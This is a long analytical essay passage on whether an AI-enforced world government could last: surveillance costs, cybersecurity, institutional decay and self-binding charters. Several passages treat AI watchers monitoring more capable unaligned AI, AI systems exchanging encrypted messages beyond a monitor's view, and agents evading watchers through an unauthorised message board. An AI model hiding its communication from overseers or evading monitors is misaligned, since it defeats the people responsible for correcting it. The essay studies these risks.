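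In 2019, Bostrom imagined a cheaper system in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software sorts the recordings and alerts a human officer when something looks suspicious. The officer can then question the wearer or send a drone. Bostrom calculated that the system would take less than 1 percent of world output if it cost about $140 per person per year. The $140 is a price at which the system would become easily affordable, not an estimate of its running cost.

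A full-time watcher at the 2022 price would cost about 600 times as much. At the historical rates, computing would become that much cheaper in 11 to 36 years, so the two figures would meet between 2033 and 2058. Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to make this happen sooner by speeding up research and making the world richer. They think AI systems will probably far outnumber humans by default, in which case constant surveillance would take only a small part of the economy's capacity.

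Combining the two designs would be cheaper still. Suppose simple software screened everything and passed a thousandth of it, about a minute and a half per person per day, to a human-level AI. Even at the 2022 price, that AI would cost only $88 per person per year, though the tags and the screening would cost extra. It seems a rich world government could therefore afford universal surveillance fairly soon after AGI.

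This saving weakens security, because a plot now has to get past only the screening software. The Concord could make the software more sensitive, but that would produce more false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each year, that would be 800,000 innocent people, or about 80 for every real attempt. Human police would struggle to investigate them all, though AI investigators probably could, and a ruler who cared little about justice could imprison everyone flagged. Bostrom suggests that a public frightened by the loss of a few cities might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each real plotter.

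### Encryption and cleverer subjects

New technology can help the ruled as well as the rulers. 80,000 Hours notes that it could help people share information to support a resistance movement, and encryption could keep that information secret. A well-encrypted message looks like random noise to anyone without the key, however many computers they have.

Encryption protects a message only between the sender's device and the receiver's. Bostrom points out that a state with cameras around everyone's neck could read the message on the screen or watch the sender type it. It seems, then, that a ruler of human subjects would need to break codes only if it monitored the network but couldn't see into every room.

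The Concord would have to inspect the computers its digital subjects ran on, because two AI systems could exchange encrypted messages without displaying them on a screen. It would also need encryption to protect the recordings that the tags sent to the police. Anyone who broke that encryption could send fake footage of an empty workshop while a crew filled it with rockets.

A watcher may also see everything a subject does without understanding it. A human guard who watched a chemist all day might not know whether the flask contained medicine or poison. *AGI and Lock-in* raises the same difficulty for an aligned AI supervising an unaligned one that is much more capable at some tasks. It proposes that the order stay at the cutting edge of AI, possibly by banning any system better than its own.

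That ban would have to be one of the Concord's most reliable laws, because a single illegal system that outclassed the watchers could help its owners evade all the other controls. Enforcing the ban would be easier if advanced AI still needed large data centres, which are hard to hide, than if a clever programmer could build it on a few ordinary machines.

A subject also doesn't have to be cleverer than its watchers to evade them, as the OpenAI agents showed with their unauthorised message board. Watching large populations of digital subjects closely would take a lot of computing power. A watcher as capable as its subject would need about as much computing power as the subject, so giving each subject its own watcher would roughly double the total. The Concord might prefer to let very few unaligned systems run at all.

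### One flaw, everywhere

All these watchers would run on flawed software. A single flaw could leave a centralised order open to attack everywhere at once, which is why Finnveden and colleagues have the most doubts about cybersecurity.

The Heartbleed flaw, made public in April 2014, is a small example of this. It was in OpenSSL, free software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic, and it let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. OpenSSL's developers released a fix the same day, but each website's owner had to install it. The Canada Revenue Agency shut its online tax services for several days, then announced that someone had used the flaw to steal about 900 people's social insurance numbers.

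The websites exposed to Heartbleed belonged to thousands of independent organisations, but they shared a weakness because they all used the same software. A world government would probably share far more software among its police, courts and armies. But researchers found Heartbleed before any confirmed attack. A government with most of the world's computers and the best AI could search its own code more thoroughly than any rebel could, and it could install a fix everywhere within minutes.

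A rare failure could still outweigh all the ordinary ones. Suppose that once a century a flaw disables the Concord's surveillance for a single day. At 10,000 attempts a year, about 27 fall on that day, and the Concord misses all of them. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of ending the Concord's rule, the day carries a 24 percent risk of collapse. Averaged over the century, that is about 24 times the risk from the attempts the system misses while it is working.

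The calculation exaggerates the danger if most plots take months, because the Concord could catch the later steps once its systems recovered. But it understates the danger if the plotters caused the failure themselves, since they would be ready for it. Worse, they might take over parts of the system instead of just disabling it. Control of the tags would show them where every official was, and control of the channel that delivered software fixes would let them send their own instructions to every police machine on Earth.

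The Concord could limit the damage from hackers by running several independently built surveillance systems, keeping some armed machines off the network, and requiring a human or AI officer at each site to approve unexpected orders. Each of these barriers slows the response to a real emergency. Some would also give local commanders the means to disobey, which brings back some of the risk of factions that central control was supposed to remove.

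## Would a world order without competitors decay?

The Concord could catch every plotter and still fall because its institutions had stopped working. For example, replacing a cracked dam might require the consent of forty offices whose rules depend on one another. Robin Hanson describes this kind of decay in *Will World Government Rot?* and suggests counting it among the drawbacks of global governance.

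Hanson says a system rots when it gradually loses its ability to change. His clearest example is software. Programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, and each change tends to tie together parts that used to be separate. Later changes take more work, so the programmers make fewer of them. Reorganising the program helps for a while, but they nearly always end up discarding a large system and writing another from scratch. Hanson thinks legal codes, firms and empires rot too.

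A simple model shows how quickly the cost can rise. Suppose changing one of the Concord's rules forces its clerks to change r other rules on average, and each of those forces r more. The expected number of changes is

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

That comes to 2 if r is 0.5, 10 if r is 0.9, and 100 if r is 0.99. If r reaches 1, the expected number is infinite.

New programs, firms and states usually replace ones that have rotted. A world order has no outside competitor that could replace it. Hanson only implies this, and he ends by asking which designs would rot least. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill starts from the same lack of competitors and expects world institutions to last longer, because they would lose an important source of pressure to change. Both could be right if an order can work badly for a very long time.

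### Software and law

The computer scientist Daniel Lemire objected that much of the internet runs on old, heavily patched software. Linux began as a tool for one kind of personal computer and now also underlies Android phones. Hanson replied in *Why Does Software Rot?* that people can keep adding to a system as long as its basic architecture suits the problem. If the problem changes enough, they usually have to start again.

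This reply helps the Concord more than it hurts it. Preventing rivals and upholding a charter are much more stable problems than running a search engine, so a small core built for those two jobs might last while everything around it came and went. Hanson himself concedes in *Can Systems Stop Culture Drift?* that simple, robust systems can keep rot to a minimum. English and most of mathematics don't seem to be rotting, and English has changed much less since 1818, after dictionaries and formal grammars spread, than it did between 1611 and 1818. He thinks AI and surveillance could hold social norms in place far more firmly than sacred texts did, if people wanted that.

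Legal history gives some evidence that a state can reverse its own decay. In the sixth century the emperor Justinian had his jurists condense Roman legal writing to about a twentieth of its length, and his empire lasted nearly nine centuries after his death. But Hanson points out that the reformed code reached most of the world through Napoleon and later European conquests.

The Concord could go further and rebuild its systems from scratch. AI programmers might do this cheaply, and the old system could keep running until the new one had passed its tests. But rebuilding everything every 500 years would mean 2,000 rebuilds in a million years. To have a 90 percent chance of surviving them all, the Concord could accept only about a 1 in 19,000 risk of disaster from each. Rebuilding restores competence, but whoever wrote the new system could misread the charter or add a secret loyalty, putting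 the order's goals and unity at risk. It would be safer to rebuild the outer systems often and the core very rarely.

### Firms that stop growing

Hanson's evidence on firms supports only part of his analogy. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 25,000 listed North American companies and found that old ones were about as likely to disappear in a given year as young ones. Half of the companies were gone within about a decade. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45 percent of these disappearances, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8 percent. If companies do rot, most of that rot evidently doesn't end in collapse. But nobody could buy the Concord and put it under better management, as a buyer can with a failing company's factories.

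Older firms grow more slowly. Hosono, Takizawa and Yamanouchi (2020), in *Firm Age, Productivity, and Intangible Capital*, found that growth among Japanese firms fell to about zero 30 to 40 years after their founding. Yet their productivity rose with age, which suggests they were not decaying. Part of the rise may come from weaker firms closing, but the researchers also credit the knowledge and organisation that firms build up over time. A world order that already controls everything within reach also has less need to grow.

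Without rivals, the Concord can also survive a great deal of waste indefinitely, provided the waste doesn't keep increasing. If it does, a lack of rivals only delays an order's fall. Suppose security and repairs take 1 percent of the Concord's initial output. If output fell by 0.1 percent a year, the Concord could maintain both for about 4,600 years, by which time they would take all of its output.

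Hanson also cites studies in which innovation drops when very few firms dominate an industry, and he blames strong regulation for the rising cost of nuclear power. These examples show stagnation rather than decay, since the nuclear plants already built can keep producing electricity. Empires support his case better, because premodern states did at first grow more fragile with age. But if the cause was that elites came to outnumber the posts available to them, machine officials with no ambitions of their own would avoid that problem.

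### What the ruler doesn't hear

A ruler can't repair a failing system without knowing that it is failing. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), Ronald Wintrobe described a dictator's dilemma in which repression makes people afraid to say what they think, so the most feared rulers know the least about their own support.

Officials have the same reason to hide bad news. In 1958, during Mao's Great Leap Forward, China announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, when the real harvest was about 200 million. The state took grain from the villages as if the reports were true, and tens of millions of people starved. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in a letter to Mao in 1959 and lost his post. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) found that provincial leaders who stood to gain most from promotion took more grain from the peasants.

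The Communist Party nevertheless stayed in power, so even a catastrophic failure of information need not end a regime. But from 1961 China imported millions of tonnes of grain, largely from Canada and Australia. A world government that had ruined every harvest would have no outside supplier.

Satellites and honest AI inspectors could have measured the 1958 harvest without relying on officials who wanted promotion. A human ruler might still ignore them, or punish the engineers whose systems brought bad news. A ruler who doesn't need good government also has less reason to seek the truth. Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin argue in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009) that a free press helps a dictator to monitor officials but also helps citizens to organise. Dictators with oil need capable officials less, so they have more reason to censor the press. The economists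 found less media freedom in oil-rich countries, especially undemocratic ones. A ruler living off the output of machines might censor the press for the same reason.

Even accurate reports wouldn't show how much better another policy would have worked, which governments can now learn partly by looking abroad. Ludwig von Mises, in *Socialism*, considered a socialist community that covered the whole world. Nobody would buy or sell factories, mines or machines, because the community would own them all, so there would be no market prices to show which way of making something cost least. Mises predicted that the attempt to create such a community would lead to worker-controlled industries or to chaos, in which society would break up into small self-sufficient groups.

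That would certainly end a world order. In his later chapter *The Impossibility of Economic Calculation Under Socialism*, Mises says the Soviet and Nazi economies survived because their planners used foreign prices. He adds that old prices would soon be useless, since nobody could plan for 1949 with the prices of 1900. Faster computers alone wouldn't solve this problem, because the planners would still have no common measure of cost.

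Mises's prediction has never had a fair test, because every planned economy has had neighbours. It also applies only to an order that abolishes markets in the means of production, and the Concord could keep those markets. Even without them, a planner that only wanted to keep its power stations and police machines running might manage by using far more steel and labour than it needed. Mises showed that such a planner would waste a lot, but not that it would fall.

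Comparing their country with others can also demoralise a regime's officials, as Caplan thinks happened in the Soviet Union. With nothing to compare it with, the Concord would govern worse and be harder to discredit.

### Competition inside the order

A bad singleton would lack the remedies that neighbouring states now provide, but Bostrom suggests that a good one might deliberately maintain different societies and regions within its borders. The table shows which of those remedies the regions could replace.

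| Correction available today | Possible substitute inside a world order | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better-run states overtake the failing one | Successful regions receive more people and money | A successful region could become a rival |
| Other states invade or intervene | The centre replaces a regional government | Nobody can replace a failing centre |
| People emigrate | People move between regions | They cannot escape the centre's own laws |
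| Foreign technology filters in | Regions copy one another's inventions | The centre may ban an invention everywhere |
| Flourishing societies serve as a model | Regions try different policies | No region shows what life without the centre would be like |

Regional competition can therefore improve schools, farms and hospitals without correcting the centre's mistakes. The Cato Institute similarly objects that people harmed by a world government's policies couldn't "vote with their feet" against it. The centre could at least test its defences by paying teams to stage mock rebellions, though their members would know exactly where the defences were weak.

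China shows that regions can compete without breaking away. Chenggang Xu's *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development* (2011) attributes much of the country's growth to provinces and cities that tried different economic policies while Beijing kept control of senior appointments. But provinces were also competing when they reported exaggerated harvests in 1958, so competition can reward lying if the centre has no independent way to check results.

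The Soviet republics show the risk of going further, because they already had borders and legislatures when the centre weakened. Even economic competition can produce a powerful region. If one region began with a tenth of the Concord's output and grew one percentage point a year faster than the rest, it would produce half of the total after about 220 years. The Concord could split up any region that grew too large, but regional leaders who expected this would have less reason to do well.

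Keeping soldiers, launch sites and the training of military AI out of regional control should remove most of the danger of letting regions compete. Hanson notes in *Dangers of Competent Governance* that governments often use competition at smaller scales, and competing hospitals would not threaten an army. But the army and the police machines, whose failure would matter most, would have no competitors.

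### After the last important invention

Decay matters only if the order has to adapt. At technological maturity, almost no new inventions would be left to disrupt it. MacAskill expects disruption to slow well before then, as fewer discoveries remain. He also thinks advanced AI would help leaders foresee environmental disasters and avoid mistakes.

Whether the order lasts then depends on how fast it decays and how fast invention slows. Suppose a disruptive invention reaches the Concord about once a century at first, and that this rate halves every 500 years. Each invention initially has a 1 in 100 chance of ending the Concord's rule, but decay doubles that chance every 1,000 years until every disruption is fatal. The Concord still has about an 87 percent chance of surviving all of them. If it decays twice as fast, the chance falls to about 67 percent. But if inventions kept arriving once a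 century, the Concord would have only a 50 percent chance of lasting 2,500 years, even at the slower rate of decay.

Technological maturity would help an order survive but wouldn't make it more competent. An order that only stops doing research is less secure, because somebody else could still make dangerous inventions. Most premodern societies avoided innovation, and Fernlund (2020) describes them as static but stable. However, they didn't depend on chip factories, so they could lose a good deal of knowledge and still be able to govern.

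### Subjects who keep changing

People would go on changing even if technology stood still. In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson argues that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have given way to a single elite world culture, and that cultures now hardly ever die, so little weeds out harmful habits. His *Beware Competent World Govt* imagines a world run by futarchy, his own proposal for letting betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve an agreed goal. If the goal were to preserve the government and please its residents, it might block every rival while humanity shrank comfortably towards extinction. (He doubts that a world government of any existing kind would last long.)

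The population could shrink quickly compared with how long a permanent government would have to last. If women averaged 1.5 children each, and 2.1 would keep the population steady, eight billion people would become fewer than a thousand in about 1,400 years. A government run by humans would end when they died out, but one run by machines could continue with nobody left to govern. It would still have failed if its goals included a human future.

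Biological evolution could also undermine a world order, though more slowly. *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, an EA Forum post by an evolutionary psychologist, argues that no regime could hold a reproducing species in the same condition for tens of thousands of generations, because the rulers' descendants would evolve different preferences and the ruled would evolve ways around their controls. Those controls would be easier to get around if the ruler were an AI with fixed values, while an AI that adapted fast enough to keep up would no longer have the same goals.

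The argument is stronger against a human dynasty than against machines, and the post makes an exception for AI systems that are somehow immune to evolution and learning. The post offers almost no historical evidence, and its author calls the claim about fixed AI an intuition that could easily be wrong. One reply points out that animals' bodies have kept control of their own cells for hundreds of millions of years. However, each body eventually dies and its offspring replace it, which weakens the comparison.

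Evolution could also favour the regime. Suppose one person in ten inherits a tendency to rebel. If the regime's punishments leave such people with 1 percent fewer children than everyone else, then in a simple model about five people in a million will have the tendency after 1,000 generations, or some 25,000 years. If they have 1 percent more children, nearly everyone will have it. Even then, machines could change their methods within days, while their subjects would need centuries to evolve. To escape the psychologist's dilemma, the regime would have to keep its goals fixed and adapt only its methods, which AI models can't yet do reliably.

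Decay would end the Concord only if it reached the systems that repair its machines, interpret its charter and stop its enemies. A government of human officials probably couldn't protect those systems, because people with the same habits and incentives would run everything. A government of machines might, if it kept those systems simple and separate from the rest. Its subjects could then live with cracked dams and bad schools for a very long time without the government being in danger of falling.

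## Is it permanent because it cannot change, or because it never chooses to?

The Concord might keep the same laws for a million years because nobody in it can change them, which would be permanence by incapacity. Or some people might be able to change them but never want to, which would be permanence by stable choice. The historical record could look the same in both cases, so to tell them apart we have to ask what would have happened if people had wanted something else.

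Four hypothetical Concords all last a million years. In the first, an AI guardian enforces the founders' charter on everyone, including the founders. The second has an ageless ruler who could rewrite the law at any time but never does. The third is a democracy that protects only its voting rules and lets voters change everything else. The fourth has broken up into thousands of colonies too far apart to coordinate. It is no longer a singleton, but the break-up could be just as permanent.

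In the Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill describes how to build the guardian. The founders train an AGI to understand the charter and to want to enforce it. They design all police and military machines to obey the charter, to stop anyone from building machines that don't, and to consult the AGI in disputes. They also reload the original AGI to check the working systems for drift.

| Concord | What happens if everybody wants change? | What could make them want it? |
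| --- | --- | --- |
| AI guardian | Nothing, unless the guardian wants it too | Almost anything, if the guardian controls only what people do |
| Ageless ruler | The law changes at once | New evidence, a persuasive adviser or boredom |
| Democracy | Most laws change after a vote, but the voting rules stay | A campaign, a bad harvest or a new generation |
| Scattered colonies | Each colony changes its own laws, but they can't act together | Local experience, though news of it takes centuries to spread |

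In the ruler's case, the answer depends on who counts as "everybody". If the word means only the subjects, all eight billion of them could want a new law and not get it. That Concord lasts because the ruler chooses to keep it and the subjects cannot change it. Similarly, if the guardian's wishes count, the charter lasts because the guardian chooses to enforce it. Defining lock-in by probability avoids the question of who has which options, but that question matters again when judging whether the order is good.

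### Can a sovereign bind itself?

Lawyers have long argued about whether a sovereign can permanently give up part of its power, which is the legal version of asking whether God could make a stone too heavy for God to lift. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered that omnipotence can mean two things. A sovereign with continuing omnipotence can make any law at any time, except one that permanently limits this power. A sovereign with self-embracing omnipotence can make that law too, but has less power after making it.

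British doctrine gives Parliament continuing omnipotence. As Ekins explains in *Legislative Freedom in the United Kingdom*, Parliament can enact any law except one that binds its successors. The ageless ruler is in the same position, because it can repeal its own decree never to change the law. The founders who created the guardian would have needed self-embracing omnipotence, which includes the power to limit itself irrevocably.

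The Danish jurist Alf Ross raised a more basic problem. He argued that a rule for making amendments can't authorise its own replacement, because he thought of legal change as a deduction:

1. Whatever two-thirds of the legislature approve becomes law.
2. Two-thirds approve a new rule, under which amendments need three-quarters.
3. Therefore the three-quarters rule is law, and the two-thirds rule is not.

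The conclusion contradicts the first premise. The philosopher Peter Suber spent much of his book *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990) looking for a way around this contradiction and didn't find one that satisfied him. Yet by his count, 47 American states had amended their own amendment clauses, and nobody had challenged those amendments as self-contradictory. In the book's summary, *Conclusions and Explorations*, Suber argues that laws are valid because the people and their officials accept them, whether or not they are logically consistent.

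If that is right, no clause can guarantee that it will stay in force. In *Attempts to Dissolve the Paradox*, Suber points out that a later generation can always decide that earlier ones had no power to bind it. A supposedly unchangeable rule may still last forever, but only if people never happen to withdraw their acceptance. He calls this contingent immutability.

Suber's *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* describes how New Mexico, almost by accident, got around a ban on changing part of its constitution by ordinary amendment. The state's 1911 constitution let the legislature propose amendments at any regular session, and only a special convention could change this provision. In 1964 an ordinary amendment to a different article restricted what the legislature could discuss in even-numbered years, and constitutional amendments weren't among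 the permitted topics. The attorney general ruled that this had changed the protected provision, although nobody had called a convention. His successor denied that it had changed anything, but agreed that the legislature could not propose amendments in even-numbered years. The legislature proposed eight in 1970 anyway, and the successor doubted that a court would strike them down once voters had approved them. Suber admits that a few opinions by attorneys general, some of which contradict one another, are thin evidence.

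Germany has a much stronger clause, which lawyers call the eternity clause. Article 79(3) of its constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, forbids amendments that affect the country's division into states, the states' participation in making federal law, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. The article doesn't explicitly protect itself, so parliament might try to repeal it first and then amend the rest, though most German lawyers think it implicitly forbids that too.

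The clause became important in 2009, when opponents of the European Union's Lisbon Treaty challenged it before Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Schönberger (2009) explains that the court built its argument mainly on Article 79(3), the eternity clause. In its *Judgment of 30 June 2009*, the court allowed the treaty, partly because Germany was not giving up its sovereignty or the power to make a constitution, which state organs may not surrender. According to Niedobitek (2009), the court thought that joining a European federal state would require the German people to freely adopt a new constitution. The eternity clause therefore binds parliament, but the people as a whole can still replace it by adopting a new constitution.

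Even against parliament, the clause works only if judges apply it and officials obey the judges. If each generation has a 99 percent chance of honouring it, the clause has about a 37 percent chance of lasting 100 generations, or some 3,000 years, and practically no chance of lasting a million years.

### When the guard is a machine

An AI guardian could remove this dependence on later generations. Suber considers a rival theory of law in which only correct procedure counts and public acceptance can't override it. Under that theory, a sovereign could bind itself forever. The theory describes New Mexico poorly, since the legislature there ignored the procedure and carried on. But it would fit a Concord whose courts, police and army were all run by machines that followed the charter. Even if the citizens held a convention and voted unanimously to abolish the charter, the machines would keep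 enforcing it.

It is harder to say whether the charter would still be law, though citizens would have to obey it either way. Suber thinks a tyrant can make valid law only if the people and officials accept the tyrant as a lawmaker. Hart set a lower standard, under which a legal system could exist even if only its officials accepted its basic rules and everyone else merely obeyed. If machine officials count, the charter could pass Hart's test even if every human rejected it.

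The guardian would still need acceptance from any human engineers who repaired or retrained it. Only a guardian that did this work itself could ignore all human opinion of the charter.

### Who holds the ropes

The standard example of self-binding is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song even though it lured sailors to their deaths. He plugged his crew's ears with wax and had them tie him to the mast, and when he signalled to be released, they tied him tighter. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. This is easy in the story because everyone has heard about the Sirens in advance. The guardian, however, would have to decide whether citizens demanding a new charter had been misled or had learned something the founders didn't know.

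An earlier book of the same name, Jon Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), is about why people and societies bind themselves. In the chapter *Ulysses Revisited*, Elster says individuals do it to protect themselves against passion, changes in their preferences, and time-inconsistency, as when someone plans to start saving next month and then never does. They can remove an option, make it harder to choose, delay it, or avoid learning that it exists. Constitutions use some of the same methods. A two-thirds requirement makes an amendment harder to pass, and Sweden delays amendments by requiring two votes with an election in between, whereas the guardian removes the option.

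Elster once thought constitutions were a way for societies to bind themselves. He changed his mind after the historian Jens Arup Seip told him that in politics, "people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth, and notes that Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast, also put wax in his rowers' ears. Seip's remark applies especially well to a permanent order because, unless its founders are ageless, nearly everyone who lives under their charter will have had no say in it.

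Ulysses needed shipmates to keep him tied to the mast, which suggests that incapacity is somebody else's choice. Elster's chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* quotes Spinoza on the Persian kings, who supposedly couldn't repeal their own laws. Spinoza cites the Book of Daniel, in which officials get King Darius to sign a decree against praying to anyone but him. When they catch Daniel praying, Darius spends the day trying to save him, but the officials remind him that no royal decree can change, and he has Daniel thrown to the lions. Darius was bound only because he and his officials treated the decree as binding, and he could have let Daniel go if enough of them had stopped.

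This reasoning works for any lock that somebody has to maintain, but the colonies have no such lock. Suppose every colony wants to get rid of its missiles if the others do too. At a distance of a thousand light years, no colony can check what another is doing now, so they all stay armed. Nobody chose this outcome, and nobody can reverse it by ceasing to enforce it. A society on one planet could trap itself in a similar way by using up a resource it would need to change course.

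The guardian falls between these two cases. The citizens may have no more influence over it than the colonists have over distance, but it has goals, which a bad update or a clever argument might change. An order that relies on the guardian lasts because the citizens cannot change the order and the guardian keeps choosing not to.

### Preferences that cannot change

The opposite argument is that what looks like a choice not to change may be an inability to change. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely. This should be easiest for digital people, who could edit the code or neural weights that store their preferences, but a good enough understanding of the brain might make it possible for biological people too. Religious zealots could make their faith immune to evidence, and party loyalists could make their loyalty permanent. Ordinary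 people might be pressured to do the same, for example by making themselves permanently unable to tolerate views their community considered racist or communist.

Some of these preferences would last because the people who hold them would also want to keep them. MacAskill's example is someone who wants to obey a religious teacher and to keep wanting this. That person could undo the change but would not want to.

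Suppose the ageless ruler chooses to be certain that the charter is perfect. The ruler still commands the army, and nobody would object to a new law, but the ruler can no longer come to want one and so will never make one. Something similar is true of an order that designs its successors to be loyal.

A stable preference isn't necessarily an incapacity. People don't choose the upbringing that shapes their values, so a preference can't be an incapacity merely because somebody else caused it. It seems better to ask whether the person would respond to a good reason to change it. Two rulers might each ban a drug for a million years. One would lift the ban if trials showed that the drug was safe, but it is poisonous, and the trials keep confirming this. The other would keep the ban whatever the trials showed, so only the first ruler's ban depends on the drug being dangerous.

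It might be impossible to tell whether a human ruler was unable to change or just never chose to. If the ruler were digital, testers could run a copy, show it fake trials in which the drug saved lives, and see whether it lifted the ban. The test would work only if the copy didn't notice that the trials were fake. The answer would often be a matter of degree, because a ruler might listen to evidence about medicine but not about whether the charter was just.

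Ulysses and the zealot also differ in whether they respond to reasons. Ulysses protects himself against a song he already knows will mislead him, and he expects to be glad of the ropes once the ship has passed. The zealot rules out arguments that nobody has made yet, some of which may be right.

### Whose wishes the order satisfies

Ord counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction and the permanent collapse of civilisation. In such a dystopia, civilisation survives but in a terrible form, with little or no value. He divides these dystopias by how many of the people living in them want them:

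- **Undesired:** nobody wants the dystopia, but competition or some other pressure keeps everyone in it.
- **Enforced:** a few people want it and impose it on the rest, as in Orwell's *1984*.
- **Desired:** most people want it, perhaps because they all fail to recognise some serious injustice.

An undesired dystopia can last only if nobody is able to end it, since everybody would if they could. The armed colonies might be an example, if their missiles made life miserable enough. An enforced dystopia lasts because its rulers choose to keep it and their subjects cannot end it. A desired dystopia can last even if people are able to end it, and may be the hardest to recognise from inside because hardly anyone complains. A regime could also turn an enforced dystopia into a desired one by redesigning its subjects to approve of it, without correcting whatever had made it a dystopia.

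Stable choice therefore does not guarantee a good future, even when everyone shares in the choice. The outcome also depends heavily on who is choosing. MacAskill thinks that people who become world dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, Machiavellian or psychopathic. They might also reflect less than other people, because nobody could make them justify their moral views or listen to opposing ones.

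An inability to change can be good. Most people would be glad to live in a world where nobody could ever release an engineered plague. The danger comes from making something permanent that later turns out to be a mistake.

### Protecting only the means of change

The democratic Concord tries to avoid that danger by fixing only its procedure for correcting mistakes, an idea that *AGI and Lock-in* presents as having some appeal. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) asks how such a constitution can be compatible with government by consent when it was written long before the people it governs were born. He answers that inherited rules can help later majorities to govern, because people need some procedure before they can debate and vote.

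Even this modest aim means restricting some people. In 1956 Germany's constitutional court banned the Communist Party in the same judgment that described it as vital to democracy that majorities "could change at any time". To protect elections from people who would abolish them, a democracy needs somebody to decide who those people are, and whoever guards the voting rules could abuse that power.

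Protecting elections would also not be enough if the government could design new voters. Suppose the opposition has 45 percent of the vote, and each year the government replaces 1 percent of the electorate, chosen at random, with new citizens who always support it. After about 220 years the opposition has only 5 percent, even if officials count every vote honestly. The charter would have to protect how new citizens acquire their values, as well as their access to information.

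MacAskill gives another reason to care about new citizens. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it may need new minds that nobody has pushed too hard towards the prevailing views. But a charter that protected all this would lock in much more than the voting rules.

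Someone who fears any permanence would object that later generations will know things the founders didn't, and that a mistake in the charter could last for millions of years. Any guardian strong enough to protect democracy forever could also end it. Suber thinks it is good that human laws can always be repealed, because this leaves people responsible for the unjust laws they keep.

The best reply is that openness may not last either. If an open society has a 1 in 1,000 chance each century of falling under a permanent tyranny, it has about a 63 percent chance of doing so within 100,000 years. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that some degree of stability may be necessary to stop bad values from ever being locked in. MacAskill adds that leaving one's values unprotected might seem reckless to anyone who worries about a future fascist takeover. But a fascist could say the same about a future liberal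 democracy, so this argument gives every group a reason to lock in its own values before the others do.

Both sides could be right at different times. Suppose building a guardian against tyranny carries a 10 percent risk that somebody captures it or gives it a disastrous charter. That is much lower than 63 percent, but the open society could wait about 10,000 years before its cumulative risk of tyranny reached 10 percent, and it would probably learn to build a safer guardian in the meantime. If the risk of tyranny were 1 percent a year, it could wait only about ten years. Those who want protection soon therefore need to show that the danger is unusually high now, as it might be if AI gave a small group the chance to seize power.

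### If reflection leads to the same place

It would matter less who held power if different rulers would end up with the same values after enough thought. Finnveden and colleagues consider two reasons this might happen. One is moral realism, the view that there are moral facts for careful thinkers to discover. The other is evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that in a vast universe, a ruler can treat its own decision as evidence about what similar thinkers elsewhere will decide. The ruler might then have reason to promote a compromise between its values and theirs, expecting them to do the same. Rulers who began with different values could end up promoting much the same compromise.

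If reflection converges, the most harmful thing an order could do is prevent it. An ageless ruler with bad values who kept reflecting might eventually do better than a guardian enforcing a fairly good charter word for word. If reflection doesn't converge, even open-minded rulers could end up with very different values depending on where they began, so their original values would matter a great deal.

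Agreement wouldn't prove the rulers right, because a shared flaw in their reasoning could lead them all to accept the same bad argument. A shared flaw would be a less likely explanation if independently built minds that started from different values still agreed. But their agreement would count as evidence only if they were able to change their views, since the zealot would give the same answer whatever the arguments were.
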